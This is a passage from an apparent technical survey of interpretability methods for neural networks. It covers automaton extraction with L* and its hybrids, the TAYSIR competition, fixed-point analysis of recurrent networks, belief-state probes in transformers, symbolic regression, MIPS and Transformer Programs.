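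They did the same with an automaton that had passed random testing with an error allowance of 0.1%. Guided tests needed 166 strings on average to find each new counterexample. The guarantee for random tests still holds, but this result shows that it gives little assurance about other strings.

The third Tomita language shows why guided tests work well. They needed 1,428 strings to find a counterexample to the correct five-state automaton, while random sampling needed 33,929. L* then added states to account for that counterexample. Later guided tests could start from those states, and they never needed more than 124 strings to find another counterexample. Random sampling, which doesn't use the automaton, still needed more than 20,000 each time.

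### What the comparison isolates

All three versions used L* and would have returned the same automaton if each had found every counterexample, so the differences between them come from the search for counterexamples. Access to hidden states did not make up for a search that stopped too early. The hybrid stops as soon as the partition and the automaton agree, which can happen quickly if the partition is coarse. Adriaensen and Maene adapted the hybrid to transformers, and their method accepted the correct two-state machine for two transformers that failed on long strings. This looks like the same problem.

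Hidden states can still help find counterexamples. In the experiment of Weiss and colleagues, they led to far better counterexamples than random sampling did, and in the table above, the hybrid found 67 counterexamples for the sixth language while random sampling found six. One could also combine the two kinds of search, since L* can use any string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

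### The TAYSIR competition

A competition in spring 2023, described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), tested behavioural extraction on networks that the entrants had not trained. Entrants had to extract simpler models from recurrent networks and transformers trained on sequences of symbols, some artificial and some from real-world problems. They received the networks themselves, so they could have used the hidden states.

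The behavioural method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) won the TAYSIR competition. According to TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, the Neural-Checker team (Garat, Iturbide and colleagues) came second. They also used active learning, the family of query-based methods that includes L*.

The first track had eleven networks that accept or reject strings, and the winners' results varied widely:

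- Five networks behaved like small automata, with between two and nine states.
- An 18-state automaton had an error rate of only 0.0002% on a sixth network, but a stronger search still found many counterexamples.
- On another network, 200 states gave an error rate of 0.12%. An automaton with 7,708 states reduced this only to 0.075%.
- Three networks did not match any finite automaton. The researchers stopped the learning early and still got error rates of 0.007% to 0.014%.
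- On the last network, the method found no structure at all. However long it ran, the automaton did not improve.

The networks in the second track output numbers, so the winners sorted the outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and treated each interval as a label. The resulting Moore machines had between 55 and 1,412 states. Their mean squared error was at most 0.0000002, so the typical error was about 0.0004 or less. Whether that is small depends on how large the outputs usually are.

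TAYSIR measured simplicity by running time and memory. An automaton with thousands of states does well on both, since it looks up only one transition per symbol, but it is too large for anyone to read. The result is therefore good evidence that query methods can reproduce a network's outputs with little time and memory, but much weaker evidence that they make networks understandable.

### Networks that match no small automaton

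A better search for counterexamples can make extraction harder to finish, because each error it finds in a network that has learned its language imperfectly can add many states to the automaton. One LSTM in Weiss and colleagues' experiments had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It made no mistakes on its training or test data. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, but 85 seconds later the hybrid found that the network also accepted "aca11". By the time limit of 400 seconds, the automaton had grown to 118 states.

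The larger automaton agreed with the network on the whole training set and on over 99.9% of sampled strings. The correct automaton must also agree with the network on the whole training set, because the network made no mistakes there. Showing that the extra states were worth adding therefore requires strings like "aca11" rather than the training set.

Weiss and colleagues later extracted automata from networks that had failed to learn random ten-state languages. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased fidelity only slightly. L* itself took most of the time, as it has to fill in a growing table after every counterexample. A single revision could take more than 300 seconds, while each search for a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

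Long counterexamples make this worse, so the hybrid returns the shortest one available. In another experiment, Weiss and colleagues took counterexamples from strings generated by a language-model network. The first had 57 symbols, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit ran out. With the hybrid's shorter counterexamples, L* had reached its 24th proposal for the same network after 128 seconds.

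If extraction runs out of time, one can still use the last automaton L* proposed, which in these tests was more accurate than the automaton built from the partition. For inspection, it may be better to go back to the last small automaton and list its known exceptions separately. For the third Tomita network, a reader can learn more from a five-state automaton and a list of misclassified strings than from an automaton with 3,945 states.

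### Later hybrids

Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept the structure of the hybrid but replaced the support vector machine with a simpler rule. If two hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ need different regions, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them:

$(h_2 - h_1) \cdot \left(x - \dfrac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right) = 0$.

This is how we split the regions of the hand-built network above. The rule requires no training, only a few vector operations.

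They tested it on an LSTM and a GRU for each of 27 regular languages, with 16 hidden units per network and a limit of 10 seconds. The extracted automaton matched the network on every test string for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Fidelity was high even where a network had learned the wrong language. On the fifth Tomita language, half of the strings the LSTM accepted were not in the language, and the automaton reproduced all of these errors.

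The test strings were short, with at most 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter ones. The search for counterexamples also went through short strings in order, so it could already have covered many of the test strings. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the method does on longer inputs.

The worst result came from the language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be a 1. An automaton for this language needs 32 states to track the last five symbols. The LSTM had learned the language almost perfectly, but after 10 seconds the extracted automaton had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of test strings.

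Flat boundaries were significantly faster than support vector machines, although the difference was smaller for GRUs. Many runs of both methods reached the time limit. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region reduced the number of splits, but the clustering took about as much time as it saved.

Transformers lack the running hidden state that the hybrid partitions, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. The recurrent network learns to match both the transformer's classification of each string and the last-layer vector from which the transformer computes that classification. They then apply the hybrid to the recurrent network.

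In tests on BERT-style transformers trained on 16 regular languages, the extracted automaton agreed perfectly with the transformer on eight. Matching the internal vectors raised fidelity from 93% to 97% on the third Tomita language and from 51% to 76% on the sixth, which the transformer had failed to learn.

The even-or-odd task gives a reason for caution about what these automata represent. The transformer was right only about half the time, and the stand-in agreed with it on 49.9% of strings, yet the automaton extracted from the stand-in agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. These figures imply that the automaton and the stand-in disagreed on almost half of the strings, so the automaton cannot have scored highly by accurately copying a stand-in that had accurately copied the transformer. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, which a trivial automaton could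 match.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when the transformers had not learned a language, the automaton for it could have around 30 states, far more than the language requires. They take this as a sign that the transformers had memorised particular sequences. But the states belong to the stand-in, so some of the extra complexity may come from its errors.

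## Modelling continuous hidden states

Extracting an automaton requires assigning every hidden vector to one of finitely many states. This works badly for a network that keeps a running estimate, because small differences in the estimate can affect the network's outputs.

Suppose a source of 0s and 1s is always in one of two states, A or B, which we cannot observe. It emits a 1 with probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B, and after each symbol it has a 20% chance of switching to the other state. A source like this is a hidden Markov model. The best possible predictor keeps track of a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If A and B are equally likely at first, the belief in A after a 1 is

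$\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \dfrac{1}{9}$.

The source may then switch, so the belief in A for the next symbol is $\frac{1}{9} \times 0.8 + \frac{8}{9} \times 0.2 = \frac{4}{15}$, or about 0.27. A second 1 lowers it to 0.226 and a third to 0.221. Further 1s bring it ever closer to 0.2205, and each value gives a slightly different probability for the next symbol.

As with the two biased coins earlier, no finite deterministic automaton can output these probabilities exactly. A weighted automaton with two states can, but only because its own state is a vector of real numbers. A deterministic automaton with a few states would give a good approximation here, but the number of states needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities a network tracks.

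### Fixed points and eigenvalues

One way to understand a continuous system is to find the places where it stops. A fixed point is a hidden state that does not change while the input stays the same. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed analysing trained recurrent networks through their fixed points, because close to such a point even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one. If $x$ is the hidden state and $\dot{x} = F(x)$ describes how it changes over time, the method works as follows:

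1. Define $q(x) = \frac{1}{2}\lvert F(x) \rvert^2$. This is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly.
2. Run the network on its task, pick hidden states it passes through, and minimise $q$ numerically from each of them. This also finds unstable points, where the running network would never settle.
3. At each point found, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$. A small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point then changes at the rate $J\delta$.
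4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $J$. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows or shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$.

A negative eigenvalue means that a displacement in that direction shrinks over time. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, the displacement persists, so the network can store a quantity there. A positive eigenvalue means that small differences grow, as they must for a network to settle on one of two answers. Complex eigenvalues mean rotation, at a speed given by the imaginary part. In a network that updates in separate steps, each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$, so the displacement shrinks if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The belief in the opening example has a fixed point at 0.2205 for a constant input of 1s. Its eigenvalue there is about 0.115, so each further 1 removes about 88% of the remaining distance to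 the fixed point.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate decisions with a system of two variables:

$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$.

It has stable fixed points, or attractors, at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), where both eigenvalues are −1. Its third fixed point, (0, 0), has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. This makes it a saddle, a point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. States approach it along one direction and leave along the other. Which attractor they reach depends on which side they started on.

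Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 hidden states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To test whether the 16 saddles mattered, they varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the state came closer to a saddle, then went past it to the new attractor. The saddle therefore acts as the threshold for changing that bit.

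An eight-state automaton would adequately describe this network's memory. The fixed points also account for what happens when a pulse arrives at half strength, for which the automaton has no transition.

An automaton would not be a natural model of another network, which produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. The search found one fixed point for each frequency, at the centre of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The imaginary parts of the eigenvalues at these points closely matched the frequencies the network had to produce, even though the network's state stayed far from the points.

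That agreement is fortunate, because a linear approximation is only guaranteed to hold near the point where it is made. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that the region where it holds cannot contain two separate fixed points or a transition between them. Investigators must also choose how slowly a state must move to count as a slow point. The paper instead proposes fitting a low-dimensional dynamical model to recorded activity across the whole region the network uses.

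### Training a small system on hidden states

Fixed-point analysis produces a collection of local descriptions. In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) instead extracted a single runnable model, using a method they call Representations and Dynamics Distillation (RADD).

The target network was a recurrent network with 50 hidden units, trained on a task that neuroscientists designed for mice. In each trial, a stimulus appears on the left or right, and the network must report the side. Trials come in blocks of 20 to 100, and within a block about 80% of the stimuli appear on the same side. Nothing signals the start of a new block. The network has to infer two hidden variables, the side of the current stimulus and the side that the block favours. Knowing the favoured side helps most when the stimulus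 is faint. At every time step the network receives a noisy reading from each side and a feedback signal, and it answers once it gives one side a probability above 90%.

Two directions accounted for 88.74% of the variance in the network's hidden states. The output weights read the stimulus side along a direction that lay almost entirely in the plane they span. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the block side from the hidden states. It was right on 82.6% of held-out data using all 50 units and on 82.5% using the plane alone. Each observation moved the hidden state about five times as far along the stimulus direction as along the block direction. Between trials, the state settled onto a line of nearly fixed points that ran mainly along the block direction, which preserved the block estimate until the next stimulus.

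RADD trains a small recurrent network to follow the hidden states as seen in a few chosen directions. Let $h_t$ be the target network's hidden state, $P$ a matrix that projects it onto those directions, and $z_t = P h_t$ the result. The student starts from $\hat{z}_1 = z_1$ and updates its own state by $\hat{z}_t = f(A'\hat{z}_{t-1} + B'o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the input and $f$ is the tanh function. Training chooses the matrices $A'$ and $B'$ to minimise

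$\sum_t \lVert z_t - f(A'\hat{z}_{t-1} + B'o_t) \rVert^2$.

The student continues from its own previous state, so an error at one step affects later steps, and the loss penalises those effects too. Ordinary distillation, by contrast, compares only the outputs.

With two units, the result is small enough to write out:

$\hat{z}_t = \tanh\left( \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.31 \\ 0.19 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix} \hat{z}_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.19 & 0.20 & 0.005 \\ -0.04 & 0.04 & 0.021 \end{pmatrix} o_t \right)$.

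The first entry of $\hat{z}_t$ is the stimulus belief and the second is the block belief, with positive values meaning "right". The three inputs are the left reading, the right reading and the feedback.

Suppose both beliefs start at zero and the network gets a single right reading of 2.5, then nothing. The stimulus and block beliefs are (0.46, 0.10) after the reading, (0.27, 0.17) one step later and (0.20, 0.19) a step after that. The stimulus belief responds more strongly at first, then fades while the block belief grows. The eigenvalues of the first matrix, about 0.975 and 0.405, set two timescales while the beliefs are small. One combination of the beliefs takes about 28 steps to fall by half, and the other loses 60% in a single step.

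The matrix also accounts for a flaw in the target network. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the network with an ideal observer that updates its block belief only after learning which side the stimulus was really on. The network cannot separate its stimulus and block inferences. It updates both beliefs at every step, so one trial with strong evidence moves its block belief too far. In the extracted model, the matrix entry of 0.19 represents this coupling by carrying stimulus belief into block belief.

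### The comparison with students trained on outputs

In a conference poster on the same work, Schaeffer and colleagues compare the RADD student with two other networks of the same size, one trained on the target network's outputs and the other trained directly on the task. They judge the students partly by phase portraits, which map how the hidden state moves from each position, and partly by psychometric curves, which plot choices against stimulus strength.

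| Network | Trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | The task | 85.50% correct |
| 2 units, RADD | Projected hidden states | 86.87% correct; reproduces the phase portraits and psychometric curves |
| 2 units | The 50-unit network's outputs | Does not reproduce them |
| 2 units | The task | Does not reproduce them; fails to recognise blocks despite four times as many training steps |

This is the closest published test of behavioural against internal extraction for a continuous state, and using the hidden states clearly helped on this task. The student trained on outputs failed to reproduce the psychometric curves, which describe behaviour, so it isn't an example of a student that matches the outputs but has the wrong internals. Two units were enough, because the RADD student succeeded with two. More likely, training on outputs failed to find a good solution that existed, as Stanton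 and colleagues also found with image classifiers.

The RADD student also had the advantage of information about the true block sides. The rows of $P$ were the stimulus and block directions, and the researchers used the true block sides to find the block direction. They report similar results when $P$ used the two directions of greatest variance, which can be found without that information. The student's higher accuracy depended on the strength of the output weights, which the researchers could set freely, so it is not evidence of fidelity. The comparison also covers only one task, and its students had only two units. An output-trained student with five or ten units might have succeeded.

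Training on behaviour alone can work for systems of this size. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fitted very small networks to choices made by simulated agents. It reported that the networks predicted those choices as accurately as the models that had generated them, and that the best network had the correct number of dimensions. The networks needed more data than simpler models did.

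*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* fits a small network to both the outputs and the hidden states of the target network, with a loss term for each. The hidden-state term uses a 30-dimensional summary of the target's hidden states that keeps over 99% of the variance, so the fit depends much less on which directions the investigator chooses than it would with a two-dimensional projection.

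### Beliefs in transformer activations

A transformer has no running hidden state, but it may still need a belief to predict well. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in transformers trained on strings from small hidden Markov models. They write the update for a symbol $x$ as

$\eta' = \dfrac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$,

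where $\eta$ is the belief as a row vector and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. For the source at the start of this section,

$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.02 \\ 0.16 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$.

A belief of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.12, 0.33), and dividing by the total of 0.45 gives (4/15, 11/15), as before.

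Shai and colleagues' main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the beliefs that all possible strings produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They then used linear regression to map its 64 values to the correct belief, and the resulting points formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fit improved during training.

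In Mess3, each belief gives a different prediction for the next symbol, so a network that stored only its prediction would produce much the same picture. In the second source, RRXOR, different beliefs can give the same prediction. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose we know where a group of three starts and have seen only its first bit. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the second bit is 0, the third must be the same as the first. A network that didn't distinguish between the two possible first bits would get the third bit wrong half the time.

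RRXOR has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained the measured distances well ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-symbol predictions did not ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer represented the beliefs well, and the researchers could read them only by combining all the layers. This makes sense, because the last layer is used only to predict the next symbol.

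A student that learns from outputs cannot separate the two RRXOR histories using the outputs immediately after them. It needs the target network's predictions after the same symbol has been added to both. The added symbol plays the same role as a suffix in L*. Other distinctions require soft outputs. In the opening example, the beliefs 0.267 and 0.226 give probabilities of 0.613 and 0.642 that the next symbol is 1, but the hard label is 1 for both. Someone who can record the activations could see either difference straight away, provided they look in the right layers.

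Finding the right beliefs in a network does not show how the network computes them. The update above processes a string one symbol at a time, whereas attention reads all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 and found that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving older symbols less weight.

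In the opening example, this gives a different result from a proper update. Before any symbol, the belief in A is 0.5. A 1 at the latest position lowers it by 0.233, and a 1 one position earlier lowers it by 0.140, because the possible switch multiplies the effect of older evidence by 0.6. Adding both corrections gives 0.127 after two 1s, but the correct belief is 0.226. In the trained transformer, the activations after attention formed a fractal with a different shape from the correct one, as the theory predicted, and the correct geometry appeared only after the feedforward step. A step-by-step belief update would therefore correctly describe this transformer's final representation, but not the algorithm that produces it.

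### Decodable and used variables

A regression that recovers a belief shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether their transformers use the beliefs for updating.

The concern is real, because a network can hold information just by retaining its recent inputs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on hidden Markov models with four states, varying how clearly the symbols revealed the state. With the clearest symbols, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.925, but it did almost as well on a transformer with random weights. The average divergence from the correct belief, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for the untrained one and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four symbols.

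A causal intervention is a better test. Abdullah X grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced the activation at one position with the centre of a chosen cluster. If the network uses the clusters as states, its output should move towards the distribution that the chosen state implies. With the most informative symbols, the divergence from that distribution fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right centre and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. With the least informative symbols, the divergence was 0.022 whether the centre was right or wrong. The intervention therefore supported a four-state description only where the symbols made the state fairly obvious. Where they didn't, the network's beliefs would mostly have been mixtures of several states, which four clusters represent poorly.

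Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues trained. They chose a new belief, changed the activation so that the probe would decode that belief, and checked whether the network's next-symbol probabilities matched those the belief implies. They compared an ordinary regression probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search, which searches for directions that have the right causal effect rather than directions that decode well.

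| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded beliefs best by far, but changing the activation along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

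$w = \dfrac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$,

where $c$ is its covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Take one direction with variance 4 and covariance 2, and another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$ and gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the direction that hardly varies dominates. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. In the Mess3 transformer, over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on a single direction with practically no variance, and the network ignored it. Testing the probe on new data did not reveal the problem, because it decoded those well too.

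The ridge probe's success partly answers the objection. Emneby and colleagues used intervention results to choose the probe's penalty, but they fitted every candidate probe only for decoding, and the chosen probe's directions were roughly the same as those found by distributed alignment search. The Mess3 transformer therefore has belief directions that affect its output in nearly the right way. However, the researchers intervened just before the output step, and in Mess3 a belief is equivalent to a next-symbol prediction, so their result doesn't show that the network uses beliefs to work out later ones. To test that, one could intervene in an earlier layer of an RRXOR transformer, swap one belief for another with the same next-symbol prediction, and see whether the predictions for later symbols change.

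The same problem affects RADD, which copies whatever the projection $P$ keeps. A direction chosen because the block can be decoded from it might have no influence on the network. Choosing the directions of greatest variance can instead leave out something important. When Emneby and colleagues looked for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction that changed the model's answers had a variance of 3.83, about 1/6,700 of the variance of the most variable direction.

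Evidence for beliefs in large language models is still limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, but in none of three random groups, a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Four of those five had corners whose meaning was too unclear for a steering test. The fifth seemed to represent grammatical person and had the highest steering score of all, 0.419, but one random group reached 0.358. In the fifth candidate, position was also the better predictor only near the corners, while a single feature predicted better in the interior, where a genuine belief would be a mixture of possibilities.

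## Programs from discretised internal states

The two-unit model that Schaeffer and colleagues extracted is small enough to print, but a reader still has to work out what its matrices do. A formula or a short program is easier to follow. Researchers can often recover one if they can divide a network into small parts and fit each separately, or replace its internal values with integers or bits.

### Symbolic regression

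Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Unlike ordinary regression, which adjusts only the constants in a formula of fixed form, it also searches over the form. It builds candidates from variables, constants and operations such as addition, division and logarithms. Many implementations use a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters formulas at random and favours those that are both accurate and short.

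Length has to count against a formula, because a long enough one can fit almost anything, including noise. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, took the best formula at each level of complexity $c$ and chose the one with the highest value of

$-\dfrac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta c}$,

which is the fall in log error per unit of complexity added since the next simpler candidate. Suppose the best formulas of complexity 3, 5 and 9 have errors of 0.40, 0.020 and 0.019. The step from 3 to 5 scores about 1.5 and the step from 5 to 9 only 0.013, so the rule selects the formula of complexity 5.

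The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so searching for one that fits a network's whole input-output map soon becomes infeasible. Suppose the output has the form $f(\sum_j g(x_j))$, with a billion candidate formulas each for $f$ and $g$. If we see only the network's inputs and outputs, we have to test the candidates in pairs, of which there are $10^{18}$. If one part of the network computes $g$ and another computes $f$, we can record each part's inputs and outputs and search for the two formulas separately, which leaves two billion candidates. At a million tests per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches 33 minutes in total.

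### Force laws from graph networks

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks. In a graph network for a system of particles, a small network called the message function takes a pair of particles and outputs a vector, the message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another small network turns the total into a prediction. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where we add up the forces on a particle and divide by its mass to get its acceleration.

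They trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles, then ran symbolic regression on the message function. For particles joined by springs, it returned

$0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y - \dfrac{0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y}{r} - 0.0025$,

where $r$ is the distance between two particles and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its components. This is very nearly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(r-1)/r$, the force of a spring with natural length 1, measured along one direction. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

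The method worked only when the researchers kept the messages compact. In one version, the messages had 100 components and no restriction. In another, the messages had only as many components as the space had dimensions. A third version kept the 100 components but added an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded components towards zero. The researchers then took the components that varied most and measured how well the true forces explained them. The table gives the $R^2$ for four of the eight simulations.

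| Simulation | Unrestricted | Few components | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $1/r^2$ force, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| $1/r^2$ force, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Compactness did not cost accuracy, since the networks with the L1 penalty usually made the best predictions.

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem where nobody knew the correct formula. They trained a graph network to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, given the clumps nearby. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. In another test, they withheld the densest 20% of clumps from training. The network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the withheld clumps, while the formula's was 0.081 and 0.089.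 The formula therefore predicted the dense clumps better than the network did, but it cannot have been a faithful copy of the network on them. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the data, which favours accuracy on the data over fidelity to the network.

### MIPS

A recurrent network has two natural parts, the function that updates the hidden state and the function that reads the output from it. Their inputs and outputs are vectors of real numbers, though, which makes an exact formula hard to find. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a method called MIPS that first converts the hidden states into integers or bits. It runs without human help:

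1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on the task and keep the smallest one found that makes no mistakes on a test batch. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed only one hidden value, and the most demanding needed 81.
2. Simplify the weights. If we replace the hidden state $h$ by $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and adjust the weights to match, the outputs stay the same. MIPS looks for an $A$ that makes the hidden values interact as little as possible. It then rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.
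3. Convert each hidden state into a list of integers or bits.
4. Build a lookup table that gives the new integers for each combination of old integers and input, and the output for each set of integers.
5. Find a formula for each column of the table and insert the formulas into a standard Python loop.

In step 3, an integer autoencoder looks for a matrix $B$ and an offset $c$ such that every hidden state is close to $Bk + c$, where $k$ is a vector of integers. Suppose a network with one hidden value visits 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so we can write the values as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden values, the autoencoder applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the cells in a grid. Clustering would also find the four states in this example, but it would give them unrelated labels. The integers preserve the spacing, so a formula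 can add and subtract them and can also cover $k = 3$, a state the network never visited.

One of the tasks is to output the sum of the last two numbers. The network's hidden states form a two-dimensional grid, so MIPS describes each with two integers, $a$ and $b$, which start at 0 and 99. For the inputs 5, 3, 10 and 2, the lookup table contains these rows:

| Old $a$ | Old $b$ | Input $x$ | New $a$ | New $b$ | Output |
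|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 5 | 5 | 94 | 5 |
| 5 | 94 | 3 | 8 | 96 | 8 |
| 8 | 96 | 10 | 13 | 89 | 13 |
| 13 | 89 | 2 | 12 | 97 | 12 |

MIPS first tries linear regression with rounded coefficients. If no linear formula fits, it tries every formula of up to six symbols. Linear regression is enough here. The new $a$ is $x - b + 99$, the new $b$ is $99 - x$, and the output is $a$, so the program stores the previous number as 99 minus its value. The 99 is unrelated to the task and comes from the autoencoder, which sets the grid's zero and direction arbitrarily because a grid has no natural ones.

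Without the simplification in step 2, a program for the sum of the last five numbers had updates such as $b - c - d - e + x + 480$, whereas the simplified version stored the last five numbers and added them.

For tasks on bits, MIPS treats $2^n$ clusters of hidden states as the possible values of $n$ bits. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, but about 21 trillion for four. For the task of checking whether the number of 1s is odd, MIPS found a program that stores one bit, $a$, and updates it to $a$ XOR $x$, where $x$ is the input bit, so each 1 flips the stored bit.

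In binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, and MIPS recovered the method children learn at school. Of the two bits that encode the clusters, one stores the current digit of the answer and the other stores the carry, which is 1 when at least two of the previous carry and the two input digits are 1. Michaud and colleagues then translated the program into a language for machine-checked proofs and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. They had to write the proof's annotations by hand.

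Other programs are correct but hard to read. One uses two stored bits and a six-clause formula to report whether two input bits are both 1. Some of the clauses depend on earlier inputs, but working through the cases shows that these clauses never affect an output. They may well describe something redundant that the network does. Anyone who wants only the function could delete them.

### What MIPS solved

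MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task but was given only one short list of inputs and one of outputs, while the networks behind MIPS trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. Luck seems to have played a part too, because GPT-4 Turbo found the program for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not for the last two or three.

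The result is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger language models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo and would probably find most of the 13 tasks easy with a few more examples. Even the small model that Tey and Jiang trained did well at recovering hidden programs from examples. MIPS offers a different kind of evidence, since it derives its program from the network's hidden states, while a language model's program only has to match the outputs.

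Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states are so noisy that a few entries in the lookup table are wrong, and the search for an exact formula fails, though a person could often guess the rule from the same table. In other cases the network computes with continuous values, for example to track which of two numbers has appeared more often, so there are no integers to find. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and on running totals modulo 4 to 8, although it solved the running total modulo 3. The exact settings seem to matter less, since *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the journal version of the paper, reports the same results when the error allowed in the integer grid varies by a factor of ten.

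### Transformer Programs

MIPS takes a trained network and relies on its hidden states being discrete. Another approach restricts the network from the start so that its hidden states must be discrete. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did this for transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs*, guided by RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

In a Transformer Program, each component writes its output to a separate named variable, whereas an ordinary transformer's residual stream mixes many kinds of information in one vector. An attention head compares one variable with another according to a fixed rule, such as "if this position holds an a, look for a position that follows an a", and copies a value from the closest match. Some heads count matches instead. The feedforward layers act as lookup tables.

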